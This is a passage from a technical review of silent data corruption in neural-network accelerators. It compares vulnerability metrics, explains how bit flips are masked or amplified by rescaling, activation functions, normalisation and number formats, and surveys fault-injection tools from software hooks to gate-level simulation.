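| Top1-acc | The top class's score is different, whether or not the class is |
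| Top5-class | Any of the top five classes is different, or their order is |
| Top5-acc | The score of any of the top five classes is different |

SDC-1 and Top1-class are the same criterion, a change in the top-1 class. The "acc" in the other names is misleading, because those criteria concern the network's confidence in a class, not how often it is right.

Some of the criteria contain others. Every SDC-5 is also an SDC-1, because a class outside the golden run's top five cannot be its top class, and every SDC-20% is also an SDC-10%. In the second group, Top1-acc includes every Top1-class error, and Top5-acc includes every error counted by the group's other criteria. Every Top1-class error also counts under Top5-class, because it changes the order of the top-five list.

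SDC-5 is a stricter criterion than SDC-1, so its percentage is lower or equal, but Top5-class is looser than Top1-class, so its percentage is higher or equal.

| Faulty run's top five | SDC-1 and Top1-class | SDC-5 | Top5-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, van, bus, car, tractor | No | No | Yes |
| Bus, truck, van, car, tractor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bird, truck, bus, van, car | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fault can be an SDC-10%, an SDC-1, or both. If it lowers the confidence in "truck" from 0.90 to 0.70 and truck stays first, it is an SDC-10% but not an SDC-1. If the fault-free run gives truck 0.41 and bus 0.40, and the faulty run gives truck 0.40 and bus 0.42, the fault is an SDC-1 because the top class changed, but not an SDC-10% because no score moved by as much as 10%.

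Li and colleagues' four criteria gave similar results for their three ImageNet networks. With 1,000 classes, a fault that changes the top-ranked class usually replaces it with one from outside the original top five, and the confidence also changes a great deal. The criteria gave different results for ConvNet, a small network with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where SDC-5 was rare and the two confidence criteria gave high percentages.

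Part of that follows from the number of classes. If a fault replaced the top-ranked class with another at random, the new one would fall outside the fault-free top five 99.6% of the time with 1,000 classes, but only 56% of the time with ten. Li and colleagues found that ConvNet's new top-ranked class was very likely to stay within the top five, which suggests that many of its faults only reorder classes with similar scores.

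### One experiment, four percentages

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher injects 1,000 faults, one per run, at random bits and cycles, with a new image each time. In 600 runs, nothing reads the flipped bit. In 120 runs, the chip uses the wrong value, but the effect disappears before the output. The remaining 280 faults change the top score, and 30 of those also change the top class.

The researcher then looks up the true labels for those 30 images. In 24 cases the fault had changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, in two it had changed a wrong prediction to the correct one, and in four it had changed one wrong prediction to another.

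| Calculation | Result | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 280 ÷ 1,000 | 28% | AVF, counting any change in the top score (Top1-acc) |
| 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3.0% | AVF, counting top-1 class changes (Top1-class) |
| 30 ÷ 400 | 7.5% | SDC-1 probability, given that the program read the value |
| (24 − 2) ÷ 1,000 | 2.2 points | Loss of accuracy |

Under Jonckers and colleagues' scheme, the same experiment gives a fault propagation probability of 25%, because they don't count the 30 class changes as fault propagation. Someone who compared this 25% with another paper's 28% would see a difference between two designs that doesn't exist.

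Two papers that report vulnerabilities of 7.5% and 3% may be describing the same hardware. To tell, a reader needs to know what fraction of the injected faults reached values in use. When faults are injected only into values in use, papers often omit this fraction because it is 100% by construction.

### Accuracy loss and resiliency accuracy

Accuracy compares the network's answers with the true labels, so it ignores some of the changes that the AVF counts. Let a be the number of answers that faults turn from right to wrong, b the number they turn from wrong to right, and c the number that go from one wrong class to another. With N faults and one image each,

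$$\text{accuracy loss}=\frac{a-b}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{class-change rate}=\frac{a+b+c}{N}$$

The accuracy loss can never be larger than the class-change rate, and it can be zero even when faults change answers. The two figures almost agree for a network that is nearly always right on the test images, because faults then rarely change a wrong answer to the right one or to another wrong one.

Tyagi and colleagues prefer to state the accuracy that remains. Their resiliency accuracy is the network's expected accuracy given that a transient fault has occurred. If the network in the invented experiment gets 760 of the 1,000 images right on healthy hardware, its standard accuracy is 76.0% and its resiliency accuracy is 73.8%. The definition is an average over every value in which a fault could land, weighted by how likely the fault is to land there:

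$$\text{RA}=\sum_{j} p_j\,A_j$$

Here p_j is the probability that a fault strikes value j (a weight, an activation or a control setting), and A_j is the accuracy of the network when it does. To allow for idle hardware, Tyagi and colleagues let the fault do its damage for only a fraction u_j of the time and use the standard accuracy, SA, for the rest. Rearranged, their formula becomes

$$\text{SA}-\text{RA}=\sum_{j} p_j\,u_j\,(\text{SA}-A_j)$$

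In the invented experiment, 40% of the faults hit a value in use, and those faults lowered accuracy by an average of 22 ÷ 400 = 0.055, or 5.5 points. Multiplying 5.5 points by 40% gives the same 2.2 points as before.

Tyagi and colleagues describe resiliency accuracy (RA) as the AVF of a neural network, but the comparison is loose. A chip on which no fault ever matters has an AVF of zero, while its RA equals the network's normal accuracy (SA), perhaps 76%. A more accurate network can have a higher RA even on a chip that is more vulnerable to faults. The loss in accuracy, SA minus RA, behaves like a vulnerability, but it still leaves out changes from one wrong class to another.

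### Weighting the layers

Researchers often inject faults into one layer at a time and publish an AVF for each. Combining these AVFs requires weighting each by its layer's running time, because a particle strike is more likely to occur during a layer that runs longer.

Suppose one layer takes 90% of the cycles and has an AVF of 1%, while another takes 10% of the cycles and has an AVF of 11%. For the whole network,

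$$0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 11\%=2.0\%$$

The unweighted average is 6.0%, three times the correct value of 2.0%. The short layer causes more than half of the errors, 1.1 of the 2.0 percentage points, even though it runs for only a tenth of the time.

The AVFs of the registers inside a PE are likewise averaged in proportion to their numbers of bits. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos combine the AVFs of a processor's structures in this way. Suppose a PE has an 8-bit weight register and an 8-bit input register, each with an AVF of 0.5%, and a 32-bit output register with an AVF of 4%. The weighted average is 2.8%, because two thirds of the bits are in the output register. The plain average is 1.7%.

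Flipping weights at random in software unintentionally gets these proportions wrong. Tyagi and colleagues calculate the probability that a fault lands in a particular weight. If all flip-flops are equally likely to flip, this probability is the layer's share of the running time multiplied by the weight registers' share of the flip-flops, divided by the number of weights in the layer.

In an invented example, weight registers make up 30% of the flip-flops. An early layer has 60,000 weights and takes 20% of the time, so each of its weights receives a fault with probability 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 60,000, or one in a million. A late layer has 1.5 million weights and takes 5% of the time, so the probability for each weight is one in a hundred million. A program that picks weights uniformly will choose the late layer 25 times as often as the early one, although real strikes hit the early one four times as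 often. In a real object detector, Tyagi and colleagues found a hundredfold gap between two convolutional layers.

Tyagi and colleagues estimate each layer's share of the time from its share of the MACs. This is accurate as long as the layers keep the array equally busy, but a fully connected layer uses less of the array than a convolutional layer does. For example, a fully connected layer that runs on a single row of a 48×48 array takes about 4.8 times as many cycles as a convolutional layer that fills the array, even with a tenth as many MACs.

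An average weighted by cycles should use architectural vulnerability factors (AVFs) that include the idle processing elements (PEs). An average weighted by multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) should use the vulnerability of busy PEs and then be multiplied by the fraction of the array's capacity that the whole network uses. Mixing the two methods overstates or understates the contribution of layers that leave most of the array idle.

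### Images the network already gets wrong

In the invented experiment, six class changes occurred on images that the network had misclassified without any fault. These may not belong in a vulnerability figure, because the user gets a wrong answer with or without the fault. For example, a flipped bit might change the network's answer for a truck from "bus" to "van".

The argument for counting faults that change an already wrong answer is that the AVF describes the hardware, and these faults altered the result regardless of what the photograph shows. A change from one wrong answer to another can also matter in practice. A self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a bus will still brake, but it may not brake if a fault changes the answer to "bird".

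Excluding misclassified images would matter most if they reacted to faults differently. They might be easier to disturb, since a network is often less sure of its mistakes. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues tested this on 30 image classifiers in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*. For each network, they flipped single bits in the outputs of randomly chosen layers, 3,000 times on images it classified correctly and 3,000 times on images it got wrong.

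| Network and images | Standard accuracy | Answer unchanged, images first right | Answer unchanged, images first wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.18% | 96.57% | 96.13% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.76% | 98.33% | 98.33% |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 77.77% | 97.67% | 98.63% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.35% | 98.63% | 99.03% |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 97.57% | 99.36% | 98.83% |

The two columns differ by less than one percentage point in all 30 networks. The correctly classified images were more resistant in 15 networks, the misclassified ones in 12, and three networks were tied. With 3,000 faults per group, some of these gaps are probably chance. The columns are probably similar because most flips do nothing, and the few that matter change the numbers so much that the original margin between classes makes no difference, though the experiment did not test this.

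Including or excluding misclassified images makes little difference, as long as the researcher does the same in the numerator and the denominator. The invented experiment gives 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3.0% with all images and 24 ÷ 760 = 3.2% with only the correctly classified ones. Counting only the 24 harmful changes but dividing by all 1,000 runs gives 2.4%. For a network with 75% accuracy, this mismatch typically lowers the measured vulnerability by about a quarter.

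Laskar and colleagues focused on how bad the new answers are. They sorted the classes by how a self-driving car should react, and called a change safety-critical if, for example, a person became a car or a bus became an albatross. A bus that became a cab did not count, nor did a flower that became a boy, which would only make the car too cautious. On ImageNet, 26% of the class changes caused by faults were safety-critical, 4.1 times the share among the networks' ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the share was 37%, 2.3 times that among ordinary mistakes. *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network*, a longer version of the work by Rahman, Laskar and Li, regrouped the classes in several ways and still found higher shares for faults.

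Laskar and colleagues conclude that networks in safety-critical systems probably need protection from transient faults even though their accuracy is below 100%. On ImageNet, about a quarter of the class changes caused by faults were safety-critical, compared with about 6% of the networks' own mistakes. This ratio of four is easy to misread because both percentages are shares of wrong or changed answers. With no fault present, the networks misclassified 20–30% of images, so they made safety-critical mistakes on between 1% and 2% of all images. A fault changed the class in only 1–4% of runs, so a run with a fault had at most about a 1% chance of a new safety-critical error. Faults are also much rarer than the networks' own mistakes.

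The safety measure can also be wrong for images that the network misclassifies without a fault. Laskar and colleagues compare the network's answer with the true label for ordinary mistakes, but with the golden run for faults. If the network takes a boy for a car and a bit flip changes the answer to "boy", the fault has corrected the mistake, but their rule counts it as a safety-critical misclassification.

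## What decides whether a wrong number changes the predicted class?

When a chip uses a wrong number, the predicted class usually stays the same. The error may disappear in the next multiplication or shrink when the chip rounds the result. An error that reaches the class scores changes the prediction only if it is large enough to give another class the highest score.

### Rescaling and clipping

In the 4×4 array from the earlier example, a flip changed a weight from 5 to 69, but row 3 still produced the correct result because its activation was 0. Zero activations are common in networks that use ReLU. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) points out that a zero activation does not mask a flip that turns a floating-point weight into NaN, because NaN times zero is NaN.

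Rows 2 and 4 ended with wrong partial sums, 192 and 640 too high. An integer accelerator then has to turn each 32-bit sum into an 8-bit activation for the next layer. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) gives the calculation as

$$\text{output}=\text{sum}\times\frac{S_{\text{in}}\cdot S_{\text{weight}}}{S_{\text{out}}}$$

where the three S values are the scale factors that relate the integer inputs, weights and outputs to real numbers. The chip rounds the result and clips it to the range from −128 to 127. In the accelerator that Jonckers and colleagues tested, the combined factor is always a power of two, so the chip only has to shift the bits to the right.

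With a factor of 1/256, row 2's error of 192 becomes 0.75 of a level (one step of the 8-bit output). After rounding, the output is one level too high about three times in four and otherwise correct. Row 4's error of 640 becomes 2.5 levels, so its output is two or three levels too high.

A flip in the partial sum itself can cause a much larger error. If bit 20 changes from 0 to 1, the sum rises by 1,048,576, or 4,096 output levels. But the chip clips the output at 127, so if the correct output was 30, the error that reaches the next layer is 97 levels.

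ReLU comes next and removes more errors. The table shows the activation after ReLU when one bit flips in a finished 32-bit sum, assuming the correct output was within the 8-bit range.

| Flipped bit | Size of the error before clipping | If the correct sum is positive | If the correct sum is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Up to half a level | Correct or one level off | 0, which is correct |
| 8–14 | 1 to 64 levels | Off by 1 to 64 levels | 0, which is correct |
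| 15–30 | 128 to about 4 million levels | 127 | 0, which is correct |
| 31 (sign) | About 8 million levels | 0 | 127 |

When a finished sum is negative, only a flip in its sign bit can make it positive, so ReLU masks a flip in any of the other 31 bits. The effect of a flip earlier in the calculation is harder to predict, because the partial sum may be positive when the flip occurs and negative at the end.

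In a positive sum, flipping any one of 17 of the 32 bits pushes the output to one end of its range. Flipping a bit in an 8-bit weight can change the sum by at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, or 64 output levels. This helps explain why Jonckers and colleagues found the 32-bit accumulators so much more dangerous than the 8-bit registers.

### Max pooling and the next layer

Max pooling often follows ReLU and typically outputs the largest number in each 2×2 block. If a fault lowers one of the four numbers, the output changes only if that number was the largest. If a fault raises a number to 127, pooling will almost certainly pass it on. Pooling therefore masks errors that make a number too small much better than errors that make it too large.

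The pooling register holds the largest number found so far, so a flip there can also change the output. Jonckers and colleagues found that almost 18% of flips in the pooling registers changed the output scores of the small convolutional network for handwritten digits, running on a 2×2 array. The effect on the predicted class was negligible, which they attribute to the register's 8-bit range and to the network using pooling only in its first layers.

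The next layer multiplies the surviving error by its own weights. If an activation is one level too high and its weight is 20, it adds 20 to a sum that the chip will divide by 256. The output then has only about an 8% chance of changing, and only by one level, so small errors tend to fade. An error of 97 levels adds 1,940 to the same sum, which moves the output by seven or eight levels. With a 3×3 kernel, the wrong activation can enter the sums for nine positions in every output channel, so a large error can spread to many outputs.

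### How the number format limits the error

The founding study of these effects is a 2017 simulation by Li and colleagues, who injected 3,000 random faults into each latch of the processing element's datapath. They tested AlexNet, CaffeNet (which is similar to AlexNet), NiN (12 convolutional layers), and ConvNet (three convolutional and two fully connected layers).

They ran these networks in 64-, 32- and 16-bit floating point and in three fixed-point formats. They did not use an 8-bit integer format.

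In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults changed the top class when the network used a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 integer bits and 10 fraction bits, compared with 0.38% for 32-bit floating point. Li and colleagues call 0.38% the lowest rate, but they also report a 240-fold difference between that fixed-point format and another 32-bit one with 5 integer bits and 26 fraction bits. That would put the second fixed-point format at about 0.03%.

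In CaffeNet, flipping bit 30 (counting from zero) changed the top class in 26.65% of runs with a fixed-point format that has 10 fractional bits, and in 0.22% with one that has 26. The difference comes from the bit's place value, which is 2²⁰, or about a million, in the first format and 16 in the second.

The fault-free activations of AlexNet's first layer range from about −692 to 663, and those of its last layer from about −6 to 16. A format that can hold numbers in the millions therefore has many high bits that the network never needs but that a fault can switch on. A format limited to ±32 avoids this but clips some correct values in the early layers.

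Li and colleagues found the same pattern in floating point. Only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the class, and flips from 0 to 1 were more harmful than flips from 1 to 0, because most correct values are close to zero. With 16-bit floating point, whose largest value is 65,504, faults in NiN changed the class in 0.28% of runs, compared with 1.62% for 32-bit. The difference was much smaller in AlexNet, at 0.32% for 16-bit and 0.38% for 32-bit.

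Floating-point networks usually don't clip activations to a small range, so an extreme value can pass to later layers. The effect of flipping bit 30, the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit float, depends on the original value.

| Original value | After flipping bit 30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1 | Infinity |
| 1.5 | NaN |
| 3 | Almost 0 |

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, exhaustively tested about 9.4 million bit flips in the activations of ResNet8, a small classifier for CIFAR-10, and confirmed that flips in bit 30 were the most likely to change the answer. The effect also depended on the activation's original value. In one layer, the same bit flip had little or no effect for some ranges of values and sharply reduced accuracy for others.

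An activation function with an upper limit can restrict the size of a corrupted floating-point value, as clipping does for integers. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compared three versions of an image-labelling network after single bit flips in their parameters. A flip changed the labels of 4.21% of pixels on average with ReLU, compared with 2.55% with sigmoid and 2.30% with hard sigmoid, whose outputs both have a fixed maximum.

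For flips in bit 30 alone, the error rate was 35.45% with ReLU, 17.85% with sigmoid and 15.02% with hard sigmoid. Much of the remaining error with the two sigmoid functions probably came from NaN. In the sigmoid network, 14.48% of the parameters had magnitudes between 1 and 2, the range in which this flip produces NaN, and capping the activation does not remove a NaN.

### Layers and normalisation

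To see how many errors disappear as they pass through the network, Li and colleagues ran AlexNet in 16-bit floating point and compared its activations at the end of the last layer, bit by bit, with those of a fault-free run. They report that pooling or ReLU masked 84.36% of the faults on average. A difference remained at the end for 19.38% of faults in the first layer and 1.63% of faults in the fifth. The five layers' figures average 8.3%, which would put the masked share closer to 92%, so the 84% is best read as approximate.

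Only about 5.5% of the faults that reached the end of the network changed the ranking of the classes. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of the errors matters more than the number of wrong activations. In their measurements, 80% of the erroneous values that led to a class change lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of those that did not.

Although faults in AlexNet's early layers were the most likely to leave a trace, they were the least likely to change the class. Li and colleagues attribute this to local response normalisation, a step after each of the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet. It divides each activation by an amount that grows with the activations at the same position in neighbouring channels. The original AlexNet used

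$$b=\frac{a}{(2+0.0001\cdot\Sigma)^{0.75}}$$

where a is the activation and Σ is the sum of the squares of the activations in a group of five channels, including a itself. If a fault turns an activation into a million while its neighbours stay small, the divisor is also about a million, and the result is about 1. The neighbours shrink almost to zero, but no extreme value reaches the next layer.

Li and colleagues injected faults into the first layer and measured how far each layer's activations were from their correct values. The distance dropped sharply from the first layer to the second in AlexNet and CaffeNet, which have normalisation layers, but stayed roughly level in NiN and ConvNet, which do not.

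This protection does not carry over to batch normalisation, which many newer networks use instead. For a number z, batch normalisation computes

$$\text{BN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2}}+\beta$$

where the mean μ and the variance σ² come from the training data, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. During inference all four are fixed, so a huge z does not increase its own divisor. In the network that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues studied, batch normalisation always widened the range of the values, and γ was the most sensitive type of parameter. All its values lay between 0.1 and 2. Flipping bit 30 turns such a number into NaN, infinity or something around 10³⁷, and the network multiplies a whole channel by it. The 2017 result on normalisation is therefore a result about local response normalisation.

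Li and colleagues give two reasons why fully connected layers are more vulnerable. An error there reaches every output of the next layer, and in the last layer it acts directly on the class scores. In *Exploration of Activation Fault Reliability in Quantized Systolic Array-Based DNN Accelerators*, Taheri, Cherezova and colleagues (2024) found the same difference between layers in 8-bit networks. When they flipped single bits in the activations of an AlexNet for CIFAR-10, 3.02% of faults in the first fully connected layer caused a misclassification, compared with between 0.50% and 1.46% in the convolutional layers.

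The 2017 study also found that faults in AlexNet and CaffeNet became more dangerous in later layers. In ResNet8, however, the exhaustive campaign by Bires and colleagues found the highest failure rates in the first three layers.

### Are 8-bit networks safer?

The limited range of 8-bit integers does not automatically make them safer than 32-bit floating point. Li and colleagues' 2025 look-back collects later results, including those for six ImageNet classifiers that used 8-bit integers. The probability that a fault in an activation changed the output ranged from 0.15% for VGG19 to 0.8% for AlexNet. These probabilities are low, but AlexNet's is about twice the 0.38% that the 2017 study found with 32-bit floating point. The two experiments injected faults in different places, so the comparison does not show that 8-bit integers are less safe.

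Narrower integers can even be more vulnerable. Taheri and colleagues reduced the same networks from 8 bits to 4 and repeated the injections.

| Network and layer | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, first convolutional | 0.31% | 1.37% | 9.12% |
| LeNet-5, second fully connected | 1.60% | 5.88% | 25.50% |
| AlexNet, first convolutional | 0.50% | 1.76% | 8.81% |
| AlexNet, first fully connected | 3.02% | 8.15% | 31.19% |

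Part of the increase follows from the arithmetic. Taheri and colleagues used unsigned integers, which run from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1 when they have b bits. Flipping bit β changes the number by 2^β, so the average change over all the bits is

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{\beta=0}^{b-1}2^{\beta}=\frac{2^{b}-1}{b}$$

which is 1/b of the whole range. A random flip thus moves an 8-bit activation by an eighth of its range on average, and a 4-bit activation by a quarter. This accounts for a doubling, but the measured shares rose tenfold or more. Coarser rounding probably also left the networks with smaller gaps between the class scores. A 4-bit register has only half as many bits for a particle to hit, which matters for the failure rate but does not come close to offsetting the increase.

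This is consistent with the 2017 finding by Li and colleagues, who compared two 32-bit formats and found that the one with the larger range was more vulnerable. Taheri and colleagues matched the range to the activations and reduced the number of bits, so each remaining bit was worth a larger share of the range. In both cases, vulnerability rose with the size of a typical error relative to the correct values.

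Taheri and colleagues also compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of LeNet-5, and found that the top-1 class changed in 3.18% of cases for the 16-bit version and 5.24% for the 8-bit version. The higher rate at 8 bits fits the pattern, but the exact figures need caution. The same comparison lists SDC-5 rates of 28.04% and 37.26%, but under their definition every SDC-5 is also an SDC-1, so these rates can't exceed the top-1 rates. The 5.24% is also higher than the share they report for any single layer of the 8-bit LeNet-5.

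The software around the arithmetic can also change the outcome. *SPINE* (2026) tested networks with 8-bit and 4-bit weights by flipping bits one after another until the output was wrong. Flips in the sign bit of an 8-bit weight rarely caused silent corruption, although they change the weight by 128 and should be the most harmful. They tended to crash the application instead, which a user would notice. An array that multiplies whatever values are in its registers would not stop in this way.

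When the software stored each 4-bit weight in its own byte of memory, four bits were unused, and flips in those bits caused little silent corruption. Packing two weights into each byte removed the unused bits and raised the rate of silent corruption.

### The gap between the two highest scores

An error that reaches the last layer changes the class only if it outweighs the gap between the top class and another one. If truck leads bus, and the fault adds δ to each score, the answer changes to bus when

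$$\delta_{\text{bus}}-\delta_{\text{truck}}>s_{\text{truck}}-s_{\text{bus}}$$

Suppose truck scores 85 and bus 62, in 8-bit levels, and the last layer multiplies one activation by 40 for bus and by −30 for truck, then divides by 256 as before. If that activation is one level too high, as the output of row 2 probably was in the earlier example, the 23-level gap shrinks by 70 ÷ 256, or about a quarter of a level, and truck stays first. If the activation is 97 levels too high, as after the flip of bit 20, bus gains about 15 levels and truck loses about 11, which is enough to change the prediction to bus.

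If truck's score had led by 40 levels, even the larger error would not have changed the predicted class. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024) measured how much the effect varies between images by flipping random bits in the input images and the layers of a network. Some inputs were extremely sensitive, while others lost almost no accuracy.

Some faults change a score so much that the gap between the class scores doesn't matter. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues worked this out for the last layer of their pixel-labelling network, which adds a bias to the score of each of six classes. Flipping bit 30 of a positive bias makes it so large that the network assigns every pixel to that class. If the bias is negative, the same flip stops the network from ever choosing that class.

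The damage then depends only on how common the class is. Always choosing a class that covers 45% of the pixels makes the other 55% wrong, while never choosing a class that covers 4% changes only those 4%. Averaged over the six biases, the calculated change is 37.29% of pixels. The fault injections gave 34%, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling error.

Jonckers and colleagues found that accumulator faults were more than ten times as likely to change the predicted class in LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 as on handwritten digits. LeNet's accuracy was 70.8% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on the digits. They argue that a less certain network has less room for error.

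Accuracy can't fully explain how often faults change the predicted class. A three-layer fully connected network classified 96.9% of the digits correctly, yet accumulator faults changed its answer almost as often as they changed LeNet's on CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this to the simple network having less redundancy.

Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) tested the gap more directly in *DEAR-CNN*, where they looked for the images that reveal the most faults. They flipped 16,640 bits in the weights of each network, one at a time, and kept each flip in place for all 10,000 test images. These were permanent faults, so the percentages do not apply to a particle strike on a PE register, but the experiment shows which images are sensitive to a wrong number.

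In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 826 of the faults changed the class of at least one image. Bellarmino and colleagues selected 211 images for which the network was close to the boundary between two classes. These images exposed 822 of the 826 faults, while 211 randomly selected images exposed 496.

Both the size of the error and the gap between the top two class scores matter. Since 211 random images were enough to expose 60% of the harmful faults, many of those faults must have changed the predicted class for a large share of images, whatever the gap. Most of the other harmful faults changed it only on images where two classes were nearly tied.

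The totals for the whole test set support this. Class changes occurred in 2.46% of all ResNet-18 runs, so a harmful fault changed the predicted class of about half the images on average. In LeNet on CIFAR-10, a harmful fault changed the predicted class of only about 5% of the images, so the gap mattered much more.

Laskar and colleagues found that correctly classified and misclassified images were about equally resistant to faults. The ResNet-18 figures are also consistent with this, since most of the networks in that study were larger than LeNet.

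## Does it matter where in the system the faults are injected?

A network can look several times more vulnerable when researchers flip bits in its numbers in software than when they flip bits in the registers of a simulated chip. Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about which of two designs is safer, depending on the method. Earlier experiments used both methods. For example, Laskar and colleagues flipped bits in the outputs of layers, while Jonckers and colleagues flipped bits in an array's registers. Injecting faults closer to the circuit models a particle strike more faithfully, but the simulations can take thousands of times longer.

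### Four levels of injection

The fastest method injects faults in software, without modeling the chip. Many researchers run neural networks in PyTorch, a software library that stores each layer's weights and activations as tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. PyTorch lets a program attach a function called a hook to any layer, and the hook can change the layer's numbers before the next layer uses them. PyTorchFI, a common injection tool, works this way. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes another tool that uses hooks and can convert the numbers to integers first, so that the bit flip lands in an 8-bit value, as it would on many accelerators. On a GPU, an evaluation with one flip per run took 87.9 seconds, compared with 86.8 seconds without faults. The user can choose which bit of a weight to flip, but not a register or a clock cycle, because the software doesn't model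 either.

The next level adds a model of the array. Saca-FI simulates the array cycle by cycle to find which number is in which PE, and it covers all three dataflows. SAFFIRA gets the same information from the equation for the partial sum given earlier. Only the layer with the fault goes through the array model, and PyTorch runs the rest of the network. Taheri and colleagues measured 16.3 simulations per second for SAFFIRA, compared with 5.8 for an earlier tool that mixed software and hardware models. SAFFIRA was also over 2,000 times as fast as a register-transfer level (RTL) simulation.

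Cherezova and colleagues use formulas to add the error directly to a layer's output, which is faster still. They timed one inference of VGG-16 with a fault in the first layer, on a 256×256 array. Saca-FI took 47 seconds and the formulas took 0.0028 seconds, almost 17,000 times faster. They run 10,000 images for every fault, so one fault would take more than five days with Saca-FI and 28 seconds with the formulas. They compare the speed and scope of the two methods, but do not show that both give the same AVF.

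Neither of these array models includes control signals such as the *valid* and *propagate* bits. Those bits appear at register-transfer level, where the simulated circuit is the one that engineers turn into a chip. ENFOR-SA, the tool that Tonetto and colleagues built for the Gemmini array, keeps the cost down by simulating very little at this level:

1. PyTorch runs the network as far as the chosen layer.
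2. The tool passes one tile of weights and activations to a simulation of the array and flips one bit while the array computes.
3. It copies the tile's results back into the layer's output, and PyTorch finishes the run.

The tool's method of flipping bits relies on the simulator updating registers in reverse order. To corrupt a register, the tool flips the bit in the neighbouring register that feeds it, just before the clock advances. The target copies the wrong bit, and the neighbour then receives its correct new value. This requires no changes to the hardware description, whereas HDFIT, an earlier tool, adds an extra operation to every assignment in the description, and an 8×8 array has 632 assignments. Given the same matrices and faults, the two tools produced identical results.

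Tonetto and colleagues timed the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50 on the simulated array alone and on the full chip, which also has a processor core and memory. With a 4×4 array, the full chip took 6 hours and 21 minutes and the array alone took 19.8 seconds, a 1,156-fold speed-up. With a 64×64 array, the times were 58 minutes and 17.4 seconds, a 199-fold speed-up. The speed-up is smaller for large arrays because they make up more of the chip, and it averaged 569-fold over five array sizes. When their tool simulates only the tile with the fault, a whole campaign takes 6% longer than software injection on average.

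ENFOR-SA simulates only the systolic array, so it cannot be used to study faults in the on-chip buffers or the global control registers.

A gate-level simulation contains every gate and the wires between them. It can follow a voltage pulse through a multiplier, as Vacca and colleagues did, and show several bits of a product going wrong at once. HDFIT can also work at this level, although Tonetto and colleagues ran it only at register-transfer level. They list other tools that speed up gate-level simulation or predict its outcome with machine learning, but say that none connects seamlessly to a complete run of a neural network.

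| Level | Example | What it can represent | What it leaves out | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | PyTorchFI, MRFI | Flips in weights and activations | Registers, timing, idle hardware, control | About 1% more than a normal run |
| Array model | Saca-FI, SAFFIRA | Flips in the data registers of the PEs | Control signals, pulses in the logic | 47 seconds per image (Saca-FI, 256×256 array) |
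| Register-transfer | ENFOR-SA | Flips in the PEs' registers, including local control | Pulses in the logic, and the rest of the chip if only the array is simulated | 6% more than software injection for one tile; up to 6 hours for one layer on the full chip |
| Gate | HDFIT | Pulses in the logic as well as flips | Anything outside the simulated circuit | Over 3 million simulator hours in the GPU study described earlier |

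### What software injection gets wrong

A tool that picks weights at random treats them all as equally exposed, although some stay in the chip's registers far longer than others. Software also treats a layer's output and the next layer's input as the same data, but an accelerator holds them in different registers at different times, and a fault can corrupt either.

A weight flipped in software stays wrong for the whole run, so it corrupts every output that depends on it. In the first layer of VGG-11, each weight contributes to 224 × 224 = 50,176 outputs for a standard ImageNet photograph. In a 48×48 output-stationary array, a flip in a weight register affects at most 48 outputs.

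The choice of injection site can distort comparisons within a network. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in the first layer of VGG-11 and averaged the results over 10,000 images. Flipping a weight bit lowered accuracy from 76.49% to 76.34%, while flipping an activation bit did not change it. They conclude that weight faults have a much greater influence than activation faults. That may be true when a weight is corrupted in memory and stays corrupted. But much of the difference would probably disappear if the fault struck a register in an output-stationary array, because a flipped weight or activation there can reach at most as many outputs as the array has rows or columns.

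Software injection also omits faults in the control registers, which makes a network look safer. But it exaggerates how much of the computation a flipped weight affects and ignores idle hardware, which both make the network look more vulnerable. These errors partly cancel, by an amount that depends on the network and the chip, so no fixed correction factor would convert a software figure into an architectural vulnerability factor (AVF).

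### Which number does a fault hit?

Tyagi and colleagues designed Thales to correct these errors without simulating the chip for every fault. They picture a grid of M cells, with a row for every flip-flop and a column for every clock cycle. A fault strikes one cell at random, so it hits a given weight with probability T/M if that weight occupies T cells.

Counting the cells one by one would require a simulation, but accelerators are regular enough for a shortcut. For a variable j of type t (a weight, for instance) in layer ℓ, the probability is

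$$p_j=\frac{\text{MAC}_{\ell}}{\text{MAC}_{\text{total}}}\times\frac{F_t}{F_{\text{total}}}\times\frac{1}{V_{t,\ell}}$$

The first factor is the layer's share of multiply-accumulate operations, used as an estimate of its share of the running time. The second is the share of flip-flops that hold variables of this type, and V is the number of such variables in the layer. If some kinds of flip-flop are easier to upset than others, the formula can give them more weight.

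In the 32×32 output-stationary array that Tyagi and colleagues tested, 30.56% of the flip-flops held input activations, 30.56% held weights, 21.87% held outputs and 17.0% were used for control.

The formula assumes that all the weights in a layer spend the same amount of time in the registers. Tyagi and colleagues checked this in the simulator for a layer with 200,736 weights, and the time per weight had a standard deviation of only 0.025 cycles.

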